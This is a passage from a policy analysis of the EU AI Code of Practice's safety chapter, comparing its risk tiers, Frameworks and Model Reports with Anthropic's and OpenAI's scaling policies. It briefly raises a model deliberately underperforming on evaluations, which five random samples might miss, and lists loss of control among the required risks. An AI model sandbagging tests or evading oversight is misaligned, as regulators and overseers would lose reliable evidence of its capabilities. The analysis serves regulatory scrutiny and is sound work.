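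A wrong forecast does not put a signatory in breach, because under the chapter's recitals the AI Office treats information about future developments as subject to change. But the forecast gives the company's managers a date by which the next safeguards should exist, and it gives the AI Office some warning. If the dates a company forecasts repeatedly turn out to be too late, it should also widen its safety margin, because Measure 4.1 requires the margin to reflect, among other things, the past accuracy of similar assessments.

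### Proceeding or holding back

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory proceeds with developing a model, putting it on the market or using it only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. A risk that it can reasonably expect to become unacceptable soon counts as well. In either case it has to take appropriate measures before going ahead. These include:

1. keeping the model off the market, restricting it (for instance through licences or limits on use), withdrawing it or recalling it, as necessary;
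2. putting safety or security mitigations in place;
3. repeating the identification and analysis of the risks and the decision on whether they are acceptable.

If the risk is still unacceptable after the new round, the signatory starts another. The chapter sets no deadline and does not limit the number of rounds, but the signatory can proceed with the model only after a round that ends with an acceptable risk.

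Under the words "as necessary", the signatory can choose between restricting a model and withdrawing it. Most of the specific steps also concern a model's availability on the market. The opening sentence of Measure 4.2 covers development too, but nothing after it describes how to stop a training run or what to do with weights that the company can't protect. Anthropic's policy was more concrete and included provisions for pausing training and deleting weights.

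### Claude Opus 4 as a worked example

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 seven weeks before the Commission published the Code, so Commitment 4 did not apply to it. But the company's CBRN thresholds and its decision to release the model under ASL-3 are specific enough to show how the Code's steps would apply.

CBRN is one of the specified risks, so every signatory has to assess it and define tiers for it. Anthropic had two thresholds that could serve as tiers. **CBRN-3** was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. Anthropic measured this help against what the same people could do with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year but no specialist expertise at the start. **CBRN-4** was the ability to substantially improve the weapons programme of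 a moderately resourced state that already had expert teams. Anthropic provisionally took this to mean raising a team with the skills of new biology PhDs to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

Both thresholds describe capabilities, as Measure 4.1 requires, and Opus 4 had not reached CBRN-4. According to its notes on policy updates, Anthropic added that threshold on 31 March 2025, less than two months before the model's release. With CBRN-3 alone, Anthropic would have treated Opus 4 as past its only CBRN threshold. The Code would have ruled that out, since it always requires a tier that the model has not reached. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy worked towards the same result by requiring the company to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

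A model well below CBRN-3 could run under the ASL-2 standards, while a model that reached CBRN-3 needed the ASL-3 standards for both deployment and security. Anthropic justified the stronger standards by arguing that CBRN-3 could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this kind of damage, with no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much. The ASL-3 security standard did not cover attacks by states that specifically targeted the company, because Anthropic judged that a model below CBRN-4 would not add much to what those states could already do. If a model was wrongly judged to be below CBRN-4, its security would therefore be too weak as well.

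Anthropic could not rule out CBRN-3 when it assessed Opus 4, so it applied the stronger safeguards. A footnote in its policy had warned that there might be a long period in which a model was not demonstrably close to a threshold but Anthropic still could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction. In the Code's terms, the stronger safeguards provided a safety margin of unstated size for errors of assessment.

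Anthropic also had to show that the safeguards worked. The ASL-3 deployment standard called for several layers of defence and for red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. The red-teaming had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get information that would greatly increase their ability to cause catastrophic harm, compared with other available tools. This comparison was looser than the one in the threshold, which measured the model's danger against the resources of 2023. The safeguards were judged against the tools available at the time of testing, and those improve every year.

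With the safeguards in place and CBRN-4 ruled out, Anthropic released the model. It said in its announcement that it had adopted the higher standard early because doing so made releases simpler and let it learn from experience how to improve its defences and reduce their effect on users. Under Measure 4.2, these events would count as one cycle of mitigation and reassessment. Anthropic could not call the risk acceptable with ordinary safeguards, so it added stronger ones, assessed the model again and found the risk acceptable. A signatory doing the same today would also have to estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm, even if only in words such as "moderate", and judge the model's overall risk.

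### What the two rules share and where they differ

In both rules the developer bears the burden of proof. Anthropic had to show that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold or treat it as above, and a signatory may go ahead only once it has found the risk acceptable. Both also rely on thresholds written before the model exists. Henry Papadatos, who had sent the drafters comments on the Code, highlighted this second feature in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), arguing that developers would have to decide in advance which capabilities were unacceptable instead of using their discretion around the time of release.

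His point holds for the tiers but less well for the verdicts. Under version 2.2, a model that reached CBRN-3 needed a defined set of safeguards, and Anthropic's managers then judged whether it had met them. Under the Code, the signatory gives only a high-level description of the safeguards for each tier and need not decide how much protection is enough until it assesses the model. How strict the Code is in practice depends on how much of this the signatory specifies in its framework. Version 2.2 also left a gap that the Code would not allow for long. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require the ASL-4 standards but had not yet defined them, whereas a signatory has to outline the safeguards for every tier, including those its models have not reached.

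Measure 4.2 has no counterpart to the footnote in which Anthropic reserved the right to lower its requirements if a careless competitor reached the same capabilities first. Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause in 2026. A signatory could try to cite a rival's conduct when arguing that a risk is acceptable, but it would have to make that argument to the AI Office. Anthropic's policy reached further than the Code in covering use by its own employees as well as by customers. The AI Act, as Papadatos pointed out, regulates only models on the EU market, so the Code doesn't cover a model that a company keeps for its own research, even if it is the company's most capable.

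### Claude Opus 5.5

By September 2026 Anthropic had rewritten the policy and renamed the thresholds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, moves the AI Safety Levels to an appendix of notes. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, uses the label CB-1 for help with making known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with making novel ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

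CB-1 is close to the old CBRN-3. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by the outside group MCNAIR, describes CB-1 as significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in creating, obtaining and deploying known weapons, which is almost the 2025 wording of CBRN-3. The new labels leave out radiological and nuclear weapons, but the Code's specified risk includes them, so a signatory with thresholds like these still needs to cover both somewhere in its framework.

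Anthropic again says that it "treats" the model as having the capability, which is a weaker claim than having shown that it does. The distinction makes little practical difference, because Anthropic applies the safeguards either way. CB-1 now has little effect on decisions about a new flagship model, because the model's predecessors have already crossed it. The CB-1 safeguards are now standard for the class, and the important judgement is about CB-2.

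Anthropic relied heavily for that judgement on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across its tests, and it did not improve on several weaknesses that, in Anthropic's view, had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. According to Anthropic, those weaknesses limit the model's ability to stand in for scarce human experts. The company therefore released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards it had used for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. In the Code's terms, the model had reached one tier but not the next, and its safeguards matched the tier it had reached. The forecast under Measure 1.1(2)(c) would then cover when Anthropic expects to have a model with CB-2 capabilities.

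Comparing a new model with an older one is reasonable and saves repeating expensive work, but the result is only as good as the judgement about the older model. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the same reasoning behind the July release of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic found Opus 5 roughly as capable as Mythos, and concluded that it had not passed any threshold that Mythos had not passed. Mowshowitz thought this made sense. The danger is a long series of such comparisons, where each model is only slightly stronger than the last and nobody goes back to test the starting point. The Code lets signatories rely on similarity to an earlier model for some purposes, but they must explain in the Model Report why the earlier model is a safe reference.

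A signatory that relies on such a comparison also has to explain what safety margin it has left in case the comparison is wrong. Anthropic uses the term in the Opus 5.5 system card, though for a different risk, cyberattacks. It chose "a temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's protections) while it worked on its classifiers, the programs that screen requests. The classifiers were blocking too many legitimate requests. One drawback of a wide margin is that some harmless requests get blocked.

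### What "measurable" asks of a threshold in words

CB-2 and its predecessors are defined in words, and Measure 4.1 does not explain how such definitions can be measurable. "Measurable" can't mean that a signatory has to put a number on the risk, because the chapter accepts qualitative risk estimates. American aviation regulators do use a number, accepting less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and Papadatos proposed in AI Frontiers that future AI rules should work towards limits of that kind. But aircraft fly so many hours that engineers can check their estimates against experience, and there is no comparable record for weapons built with the help of AI.

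On a strict reading, a model would reach a tier by scoring above a fixed mark on a named test, or by helping novices outperform a control group by a fixed factor. The AI Office could check the result, and the company could not move the mark after seeing the score. The first version of Anthropic's policy was closer to this. It relied on tests specified in advance, which Anthropic replaced in October 2024 with a written case that a model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between a model and the threshold, because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

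Those are good reasons, and they also count against the strict reading of the Code. Mowshowitz complained that the autonomy tests for Opus 5 were already saturated, meaning the model scored too high for the results to be very informative. A framework tied to such tests would have to change every few months. The loosest reading is no better, because any threshold would qualify if "measurable" only meant that some test had some bearing on it.

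A more sensible reading lets the signatory describe the tier in words, provided it also says in advance what evidence would show that a model had reached it. CBRN-3 partly meets this standard. It specifies the attacker's education, the time and money available, and a fixed baseline. Without a fixed baseline, a company that compares each model with the tools already on the market, including its own last model, will usually find that the new one adds little. But CBRN-3 doesn't define how much help counts as significant. Anthropic admitted in footnotes that it was unsure how to choose a threshold and that the comparison with 2023 was hard to make in practice. It worked from a list of specific capabilities of concern, which it kept confidential but planned to share with bodies such as AI safety institutes. It also promised to publish, where possible, the test results that would indicate a model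 was no longer safe to store under ASL-2. If the AI Office could see such a list, and know which results would count, before testing began, CBRN-3 would be measurable in a useful sense.

The higher threshold is harder to assess because no company can run a trial in which young biologists build a state-grade weapon with and without a model's help. Companies have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of single steps or experts' opinions of the model's advice. MCNAIR's review of Mythos 5.1 found this evidence thin. To the reviewers' knowledge, the newest automated test for CB-2 was an RNA sequence design task that Anthropic had introduced in May 2026. They urged Anthropic to develop new tests with outside groups, run more tests with human participants and commission independent risk assessments.

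Anthropic also changed the threshold's wording while its models were getting closer to it. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of a change disclosed in the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, CB-2 had previously focused on help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the recent changes to the policy. Anthropic called the May change a clarification, and the more specific wording should be easier to test. The new threshold also looks harder to reach. A model that greatly helps an expert team without replacing a leading specialist from start to finish might well have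 met the old description but would not meet the new one.

The Code allows a signatory to reword a risk tier if it records how and why it updated its framework. From that record, the AI Office could see that the wording had changed, but not whether the company changed it because it understood the danger better or because a model was close to reaching the tier.

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy in February, it conceded that capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, as *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reported. Putting a number in the threshold removes only some of this ambiguity. In version 2.2, the higher threshold for AI research was a roughly thousandfold increase in effective compute within a year, about two years' progress at the usual rate. In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic instead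 reports that its internal measures show no sustained twofold acceleration in the pace of development attributable to AI. Both figures are precise, but someone still has to decide how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and reasonable people inside the same company could disagree.

The list of disqualifying weaknesses is the most promising basis for a CB-2 test. If Anthropic fixed that list before testing its next model, a model with none of those weaknesses would have reached the tier, and an outsider could check the result. If it writes the list after testing, it can find a new weakness in every model, even in good faith, and keep concluding that none has reached CB-2.

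## The safety framework and the model report

An outsider can check a company's list of disqualifying weaknesses only if the company writes it down before testing and shares it. The Code addresses this by having signatories write two documents, a Safety and Security Framework (the Framework) for the whole company and a Model Report for each model. Signatories give the AI Office access to both, but they don't have to wait for its approval before launching a model.

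### What goes into the Framework

Measure 1.1, as Samwald and colleagues drafted it, requires a high-level description of what the signatory does, or plans to do, to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Framework must also contain:

- the "trigger points" at which the signatory will run lighter tests on a model, with reasons for choosing them;
- its acceptance criteria and risk tiers, with the safeguards outlined for each tier and the forecasts of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far;
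- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to develop or release models, and by what process;
- who in the company is responsible for which part of the work;
- how it will update the Framework, and how it will determine that an update has final approval.

Measure 1.2 requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, and again whenever something undermines the earlier conclusion. Because full assessments are slow and expensive, the signatory runs lighter tests at trigger points in between. These tests are often automated and need not meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. A trigger point might come after a certain amount of training, or before the signatory gives the model new tools or more users. If the tests or a serious incident reveal something worrying, the signatory widens the assessment or starts a full one.

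In version 2.2 of Anthropic's scaling policy, the triggers determined whether a model got a full assessment. Under the Code, a signatory must fully assess every model with systemic risk before placing it on the market, but it may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

### A calendar for one launch

A signatory must confirm its Framework by the earlier of two dates. One is four weeks after it notifies the Commission that a model meets, or will meet, the conditions for systemic risk. The other is two weeks before it puts the model on the market. Suppose a developer notifies the Commission on 1 March and launches on 1 April. The four-week rule gives 29 March and the two-week rule gives 18 March, so the developer has until 18 March. If it uses all the time the Code allows and no public holidays intervene, the rest of the calendar looks like this:

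| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 March | The company confirms its Framework |
| 25 March | The AI Office gets the unredacted Framework (five business days) |
| 1 April | The model launches, and the AI Office gets the Model Report or an interim version |
| 22 April | The AI Office gets the full Model Report, if it has accepted a delay (15 business days) |
| 1 October | The AI Office gets an updated Model Report, if the model is still among the company's most capable |
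| 1 April of the next year | The company assesses its Framework |

In this example, the AI Office has the Framework for one week before launch, which is little time to review a document that covers a company's whole approach to risk.

The schedule in that example is tight, though. The two deadlines coincide when a launch comes exactly six weeks after notification, and for any later launch the four-week deadline comes first. A developer that estimates its training computation in advance, as the Commission expects, will usually notify months before launch. Its Framework would then be ready while the model was still training, before the company knew how the finished model would score. Thresholds need to be set before the results are known if they are to constrain the company. This protection is strongest for a company's first model under the Code. The Framework covers the whole company and the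 company can revise it at any time, so for later models the deadline guarantees only that some version exists.

In the chapter, a Framework or Model Report is "confirmed" when it has received the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require. The company therefore defines the event that starts the five business days. On a literal reading, a change that staff already follow but the board has not yet approved would not start that period.

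### The yearly assessment

The signatory must assess its Framework within twelve months of launch, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework, or its adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined. Such grounds include a planned change in how the signatory develops models, safeguards that are becoming less effective, and a near miss involving a similar model, even a competitor's.

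The assessment covers adequacy and adherence. For adequacy, the company asks whether its processes suit the risks of its models, as it uses those models now and as it expects to use them over the next 12 months. For adherence, it lists when it did not follow the Framework and why, along with the measures it needs to keep following it. If any of this suggests future lapses, the company has to make a plan to prevent them.

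The list of lapses would interest a regulator more than anything else in the assessment, but the chapter does not require the company to send it. The AI Office automatically receives the Framework and its updates, each with a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the company changed the text. For the rest, Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of their processes and key decisions and provide the information when the AI Office asks. A company could therefore break its own Framework, record and correct the lapse, and not tell the AI Office unless asked.

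### How the Framework differs from a scaling policy

When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it said the Frameworks "build upon" its own Responsible Scaling Policy. The two are similar in content, since both tie safeguards to capability thresholds, assign responsibility and keep a history of changes.

Anthropic published the RSP in full, and no authority had a right to see more. Under the Code, the AI Office gets the whole Framework, but the public may get only a summary. A company that replaced its published policy with a Framework could therefore tell the public less than before while telling a regulator more.

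An unredacted framework can still omit a good deal, because Measure 1.1 requires only high-level descriptions of the signatory's processes and safeguards. Anthropic's confidential list of worrying CBRN capabilities, for example, might never appear in one. The AI Office could ask for the list on the ground that tiers have to be measurable.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), an American nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a table comparing the Code's measures with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Three of the five frameworks were issued or revised in the ten weeks or so after the Commission published the Code. The Code may or may not have prompted them, but developers were still publishing frameworks under their own titles. The table also has columns for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but lists no framework for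 any of them.

### What goes into the Model Report

Commitment 7 requires a Model Report before a model goes on the market. The central part, Measure 7.2, requires the signatory to justify in detail why it judges the risks acceptable, including its safety margins and the conditions that would overturn that judgement. The signatory must also describe how it decided to proceed and whether external evaluators or other outside parties influenced the decision.

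The rest of the report gives evidence and context. The signatory describes how it trained the model, how people are expected to use it, and whether it uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It specifies how it wants the model to behave, including which principles take priority, which topics the model should refuse, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message). It describes its safeguards and their limitations, names the kinds of attacker its security measures are meant to stop, and explains how the measures would stop them. It also outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how later models may differ.

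Measure 7.5 requires signatories to tell the AI Office about developments that materially change the risk landscape, such as a new architecture that makes models much more capable with the same computation, or a training method that makes a model's written reasoning harder for people to follow. Companies usually treat such information as trade secrets. Candid reports would let the AI Office learn of some advances before other developers do.

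Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail. A company can also write one report for several models if it cannot explain the risks of one without the others.

### The test results and the five samples

The signatory estimates each systemic risk and compares the level of risk when its safeguards are in place with the level when testers have drawn out everything the model can do. It has to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and explain how it ran and scored each test. It also compares the model's scores with human baselines where they exist.

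With each relevant evaluation, the signatory must also provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These sometimes let a reader spot a misleading score, since a model may fail a task because the testing software crashed, or pass because the answer was in its training data. The samples must be random because a company might otherwise be tempted to pick flattering ones.

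Five random samples are enough to show what a test looks like but too few to catch rare behaviour. If a model deliberately underperformed in one run out of ten, five random samples would include none of those runs 59 percent of the time (0.9^5). The chapter partly makes up for this by requiring signatories to include any particular run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and to supply a sufficiently large number of random samples if the AI Office asks. The first duty depends on the company noticing the run and admitting that it matters, and the second on the AI Office having the staff to read what it requests.

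Signatories must also attach any available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators and reviewers keep control over publishing their findings, and attaching a report does not mean the signatory endorses it. A signatory that used no outside evaluator for its model evaluations must explain why it was exempt.

### Late reports and six-monthly updates

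The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The signatory can't redact the report unless national security law requires it. The signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding and the changes to the risk landscape, but can leave out the full test results, the samples and the description of safeguards.

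The AI Office may therefore have the company's argument without most of the evidence for up to three weeks. This is tolerable for a model that runs on the company's own servers, because the company can still restrict or withdraw it. The Code allows the same delay for a model whose weights anyone can download, where it is much worse because nobody can recall the weights if the full report turns out to be weak.

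After launch, the signatory has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification, such as a serious incident, new tools for the model or a better method of testing it. If the signatory itself is making a change that would do this, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before it releases the changed model.

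Signatories must also update the reports for their most capable models on the market at least every six months. There are three exceptions: the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, the tools and access it has) have not changed since the last report; the company will launch a more capable model within a month; or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every identified risk. At the recent pace of releases, the six-month rule may rarely apply. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September, so few of its models remain its most capable for six months. The AI Office still gets a new report with each new model. The rule matters more for a company that keeps improving one flagship model for a long time.

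### The internal reports and system cards that came before

The Model Report covers the same subjects as the Capability Report and the Safeguards Report that Anthropic wrote under version 2.2, and it is sent outside the company.

The report's purpose changed along with its reader. The Capability Report was advice to managers who could still decide against a release. A Model Report has to describe how the company decided to go ahead, so the company must finish it after that decision, and a model it holds back never needs one. The AI Office will therefore see only Model Reports that conclude the risks are acceptable, and it won't learn from them how often, or why, companies find the risks unacceptable.

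System cards, which developers publish with new models, are the public precursors of the Model Report. Anthropic says that its cards cover capabilities and benchmark results, known limitations and risks, safety tests, red-teaming and training, all of which also have a place in the Model Report. Developers decide what goes into a system card, but the Code sets minimum contents for the Model Report, including material that few companies would publish, such as random samples from every relevant test and a description of their security. The Oxford Martin report *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* draws its company precedents from model cards as well as safety frameworks, and warns that a match with the Code does not indicate legal compliance.

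System cards tend to be better at reporting results than at justifying conclusions from them. Since February 2026 Anthropic has also published a Risk Report every three to six months, which explains whether the company should continue developing and deploying its models given the risks. The sabotage section of the first report, for February 2026, starts from a threat model, identifies the relevant models and supports its conclusion with numbered claims, for example about experience with earlier models and the incentives that training creates. This is close to what Measure 7.2 means by a detailed justification. But a Risk Report follows a schedule and can cover several models, while a Model Report has to be ready for a particular launch.

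### What the public sees

Measure 10.2 requires a signatory to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The signatory may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must describe the assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. A signatory need not publish a Model Report summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer", or a Framework summary if all its models meet that description.

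The text does not specify who decides when publication is necessary, so the signatory will make the initial decision. The better reading is that publication usually helps, because independent researchers find mistakes in risk assessments and other developers learn from the safeguards. The chapter's recitals support this reading, since under them signatories should interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. A company that wanted to publish nothing could still argue that the AI Office has the full documents and that a summary on a website makes nobody safer. Even under a generous reading, the company publishes only a summary, and readers can't tell whether it left something out because the information was dangerous, commercially sensitive or embarrassing.

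The largest American developers that joined the Seoul commitments have already promised to publish a safety framework. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required developers of the most powerful models to publish one since 1 January 2026. The European rules complement California's by giving a regulator the unredacted version of the framework that the public reads.

### METR's example framework

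The chapter includes no template for either document. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote one for the Framework based on the third draft of the Code, and updated it in August 2025, a month after the final text came out. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written from the perspective of an imaginary developer, and anyone may copy it without permission. Some parts are finished text and others are placeholders, such as a note to add the company's reasons for its chosen trigger points.

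In METR's example Framework, one tier for cyber offence covers models that can carry out damaging attacks by themselves for no more than human experts would cost. METR's test for this tier is whether a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would need security that stops most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company would have to check the identity of customers who wanted its advanced hacking abilities. METR cautioned that the Code does not prescribe these tiers and that the safeguards might not be enough for them.

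METR revised the example in November 2025 to take account of California's SB 53, and added a key that marks the source of each passage. Some passages come from the Code's list of required contents or from the AI Act, some from the Code's general requirement for a high-level description, and some from SB 53. The rest are METR's suggestions, including best practices, which METR included because Commitment 1 expects signatories to go beyond them. The key shows how much of a Framework is a matter of choice. METR interpreted "high-level description" to mean an account of how the company will meet Commitments 2 to 6, which cover everything from identifying risks to securing the model weights.

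The November version also has more specific triggers for testing. The imaginary company runs light tests each time effective compute doubles, after each phase of fine-tuning, and before it gives the model to new teams, adds new tools or uses it for important internal work. It repeats the full assessment of its most capable models every six months, with the same exceptions as in the Code.

METR also changed its disclaimer. In August it wrote that the example did not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework, and in November that it did not believe the example was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. Commitment 1 requires a state-of-the-art Framework, so by METR's own account, a company that adopted the example unchanged would not meet the commitment.

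### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document for regulators, on 28 May 2026. In California it is the framework that SB 53 requires, and in the EU it is the public summary of the Framework that OpenAI prepared under the Code. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties.

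The summary closely follows the Code's structure, covering the four specified risks, safety margins, Model Reports, incident reporting, responsibility and the yearly assessment. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is the legal provider of its models in the EU, and the subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk there. OpenAI promises to publish a changelog within 30 days of a material update, whereas the Code sets no deadline for telling the public.

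In several places, though, the summary is looser than the Code:

- The Code requires an updated Model Report for the most capable models every six months unless an exception applies. OpenAI writes that it will *determine whether* to update the report every six months, and that it won't need to if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. The Code's exception has no such qualifier and also refers to propensities and affordances, so a model that had gained new tools but no new skills would need an update under the Code and might not under OpenAI's wording.
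- The Code requires lighter tests at defined trigger points throughout a model's life. OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run them.
- The Code requires tiers for all four specified risks. OpenAI describes three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control but none for harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory.
- The Code requires forecasts of when the company will reach higher tiers. The summary has no section on them.

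None of this proves a breach, because the full Framework, which the AI Office can access, may contain what the summary lacks. OpenAI argues that monitoring for influence campaigns after release works better against manipulation than testing a model beforehand. It may be right, but the Code makes no exception on that ground. The summary doesn't show whether OpenAI has written tiers for manipulation and kept them confidential or has not written them yet.

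Two months later, on 31 July, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) gave a broader account of the company's record and presented its work under the Code mostly as a continuation of what it already did. It mentioned testing before release, system cards, outside experts who take part in testing, and the company's published Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Measure 7.1 of the Code evidently refers to documents like this, because it describes a statement of intended behaviour as "often known as a 'model specification'". OpenAI said that the Frontier Governance Framework builds on its Preparedness Framework, "in place since 2023". The account supports the view that the Code turned existing practices into commitments, but it is weak evidence of compliance, because OpenAI did not go through the Code measure by measure or mention any Model Report it had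 sent to the AI Office.

Differences like those between OpenAI's wording and the Code's may be settled in a Signatory Taskforce set up by the signatories. According to the European Commission, the AI Office chairs the taskforce, which is meant to ensure that companies apply the Code consistently.

### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic divided its documents in the same way, five months before OpenAI. On 19 December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it announced a Frontier Compliance Framework for complying with that law "and other regulatory requirements". It said the RSP would remain its voluntary policy, reflecting what the company considers best practice even where that exceeds or differs from the law.

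Anthropic did not name the EU's Code in that announcement, but the scope of the compliance framework suggests a connection. In December it covered cyber offence, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, according to Anthropic's transparency hub, it also covered harmful manipulation, the last of the four risks the Code lists. The RSP still had thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. Readers therefore have to look in the compliance framework, not the better-known RSP, to learn how Anthropic handles manipulation or cyberattacks as systemic risks.

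Under the Code, a signatory's commitments apply to the Framework it confirms and gives to the AI Office. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore each revise their voluntary policy without changing the document they wrote for regulators, as long as that document remains accurate. If the voluntary policy is stricter, Commitment 1 does not oblige the company to keep it that way.

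## What the Code requires beyond company policies

Developers with scaling policies had already promised most of the work that the Framework and the Model Report require, though in a different form. The rest of the Safety and Security chapter contains duties that few developers, and in some cases none, had taken on by July 2025. Much of the evidence is in tables that the Future of Life Institute published in November 2025, which compare the Code's measures with the policies of eight developers. Z.ai was one of three Chinese developers without a framework, although it had promised one at Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu.

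The tables are an imperfect record of company practice in mid-2025. The institute worked mainly from published frameworks, so a company may do more than its entry shows. Anthropic's May 2025 policy and OpenAI's April 2025 policy give the clearest comparison because the other three frameworks came after the Code.

### Four risks for every signatory

A scaling policy covers the dangers that the company picks. Under Commitment 2, as Samwald and colleagues wrote it, every signatory has to assess four specified risks, whatever else it finds:

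- **CBRN:** the model enables attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, for instance by making weapons much easier to get or much more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
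- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The five published frameworks covered these risks unevenly:

| Risk | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Meta, July 2025 | xAI, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Yes | Biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological under research | Yes | Biological and chemical | Yes, mainly biological and chemical |
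| Loss of control | Partly, through automated AI research | Partly, through AI self-improvement | Yes, with an exploratory approach to misalignment | No | Yes |
| Cyber offence | Under assessment, no threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a form of malicious use |
| Harmful manipulation | No | No | Yes | No | Only as a tendency to deceive users |

Two days after the Code came out, Henry Papadatos wrote in AI Frontiers that no company's framework dealt comprehensively with all four risks. He said that Anthropic's policy lacked comprehensive risk management for cyberattacks and did not address manipulation, and that Meta's omitted loss of control. His description mostly matches the companies' documents.

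Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) only listed cyberattack capabilities for further investigation. Anthropic promised to consult experts, test its models before or after release, and consider limiting access to the most capable ones. The policy set no threshold and specified no safeguards, partly because the same skills might help defenders enough to make stronger safeguards unnecessary. A model that became very good at hacking would therefore have automatically triggered only further assessment.

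Papadatos slightly overstated his point about manipulation. Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models in a footnote and explained that it did not yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. The policy still didn't tie any release decision to manipulation. Anthropic's rules for customers banned using Claude to spread misinformation, but that ban doesn't help the company decide whether a model is safe to release.

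Papadatos's claim about Meta is correct. The institute's entry for Meta lists cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons as the most urgent dangers and does not include a model escaping human control. Meta also left out manipulation and nuclear and radiological weapons, which Papadatos did not mention.

Google DeepMind came closest to covering the Code's full list of risks when the Code appeared. Its February 2025 framework already included deceptive alignment, so the main gap was manipulation. Version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025, about ten weeks after the Code, added harmful manipulation as a form of misuse and a broader exploratory section on misalignment.

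The Code may have been the cause, since the European Commission lists Google as a signatory, but the timing doesn't establish that. Drafts of the Code had included manipulation since November 2024, and OpenAI had tracked persuasion as early as 2023. According to the institute, Google DeepMind attributed its choice of risks to early research on where severe harm was most likely.

The documents that Anthropic and OpenAI later wrote for regulators are better evidence of the Code's influence. Both companies address manipulation in these documents, though OpenAI does so only in an exploratory way, and neither includes it in the thresholds in its voluntary policies.

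### Looking for risks that are not on the list

The four specified risks are a minimum. Each signatory must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to privacy, economic security and animal welfare, as well as the concentration of power.

A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affect the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. The risk that a model could let a small group run a security service almost without staff might meet all three criteria. For each systemic risk, signatories must also write scenarios describing how the harm could happen.

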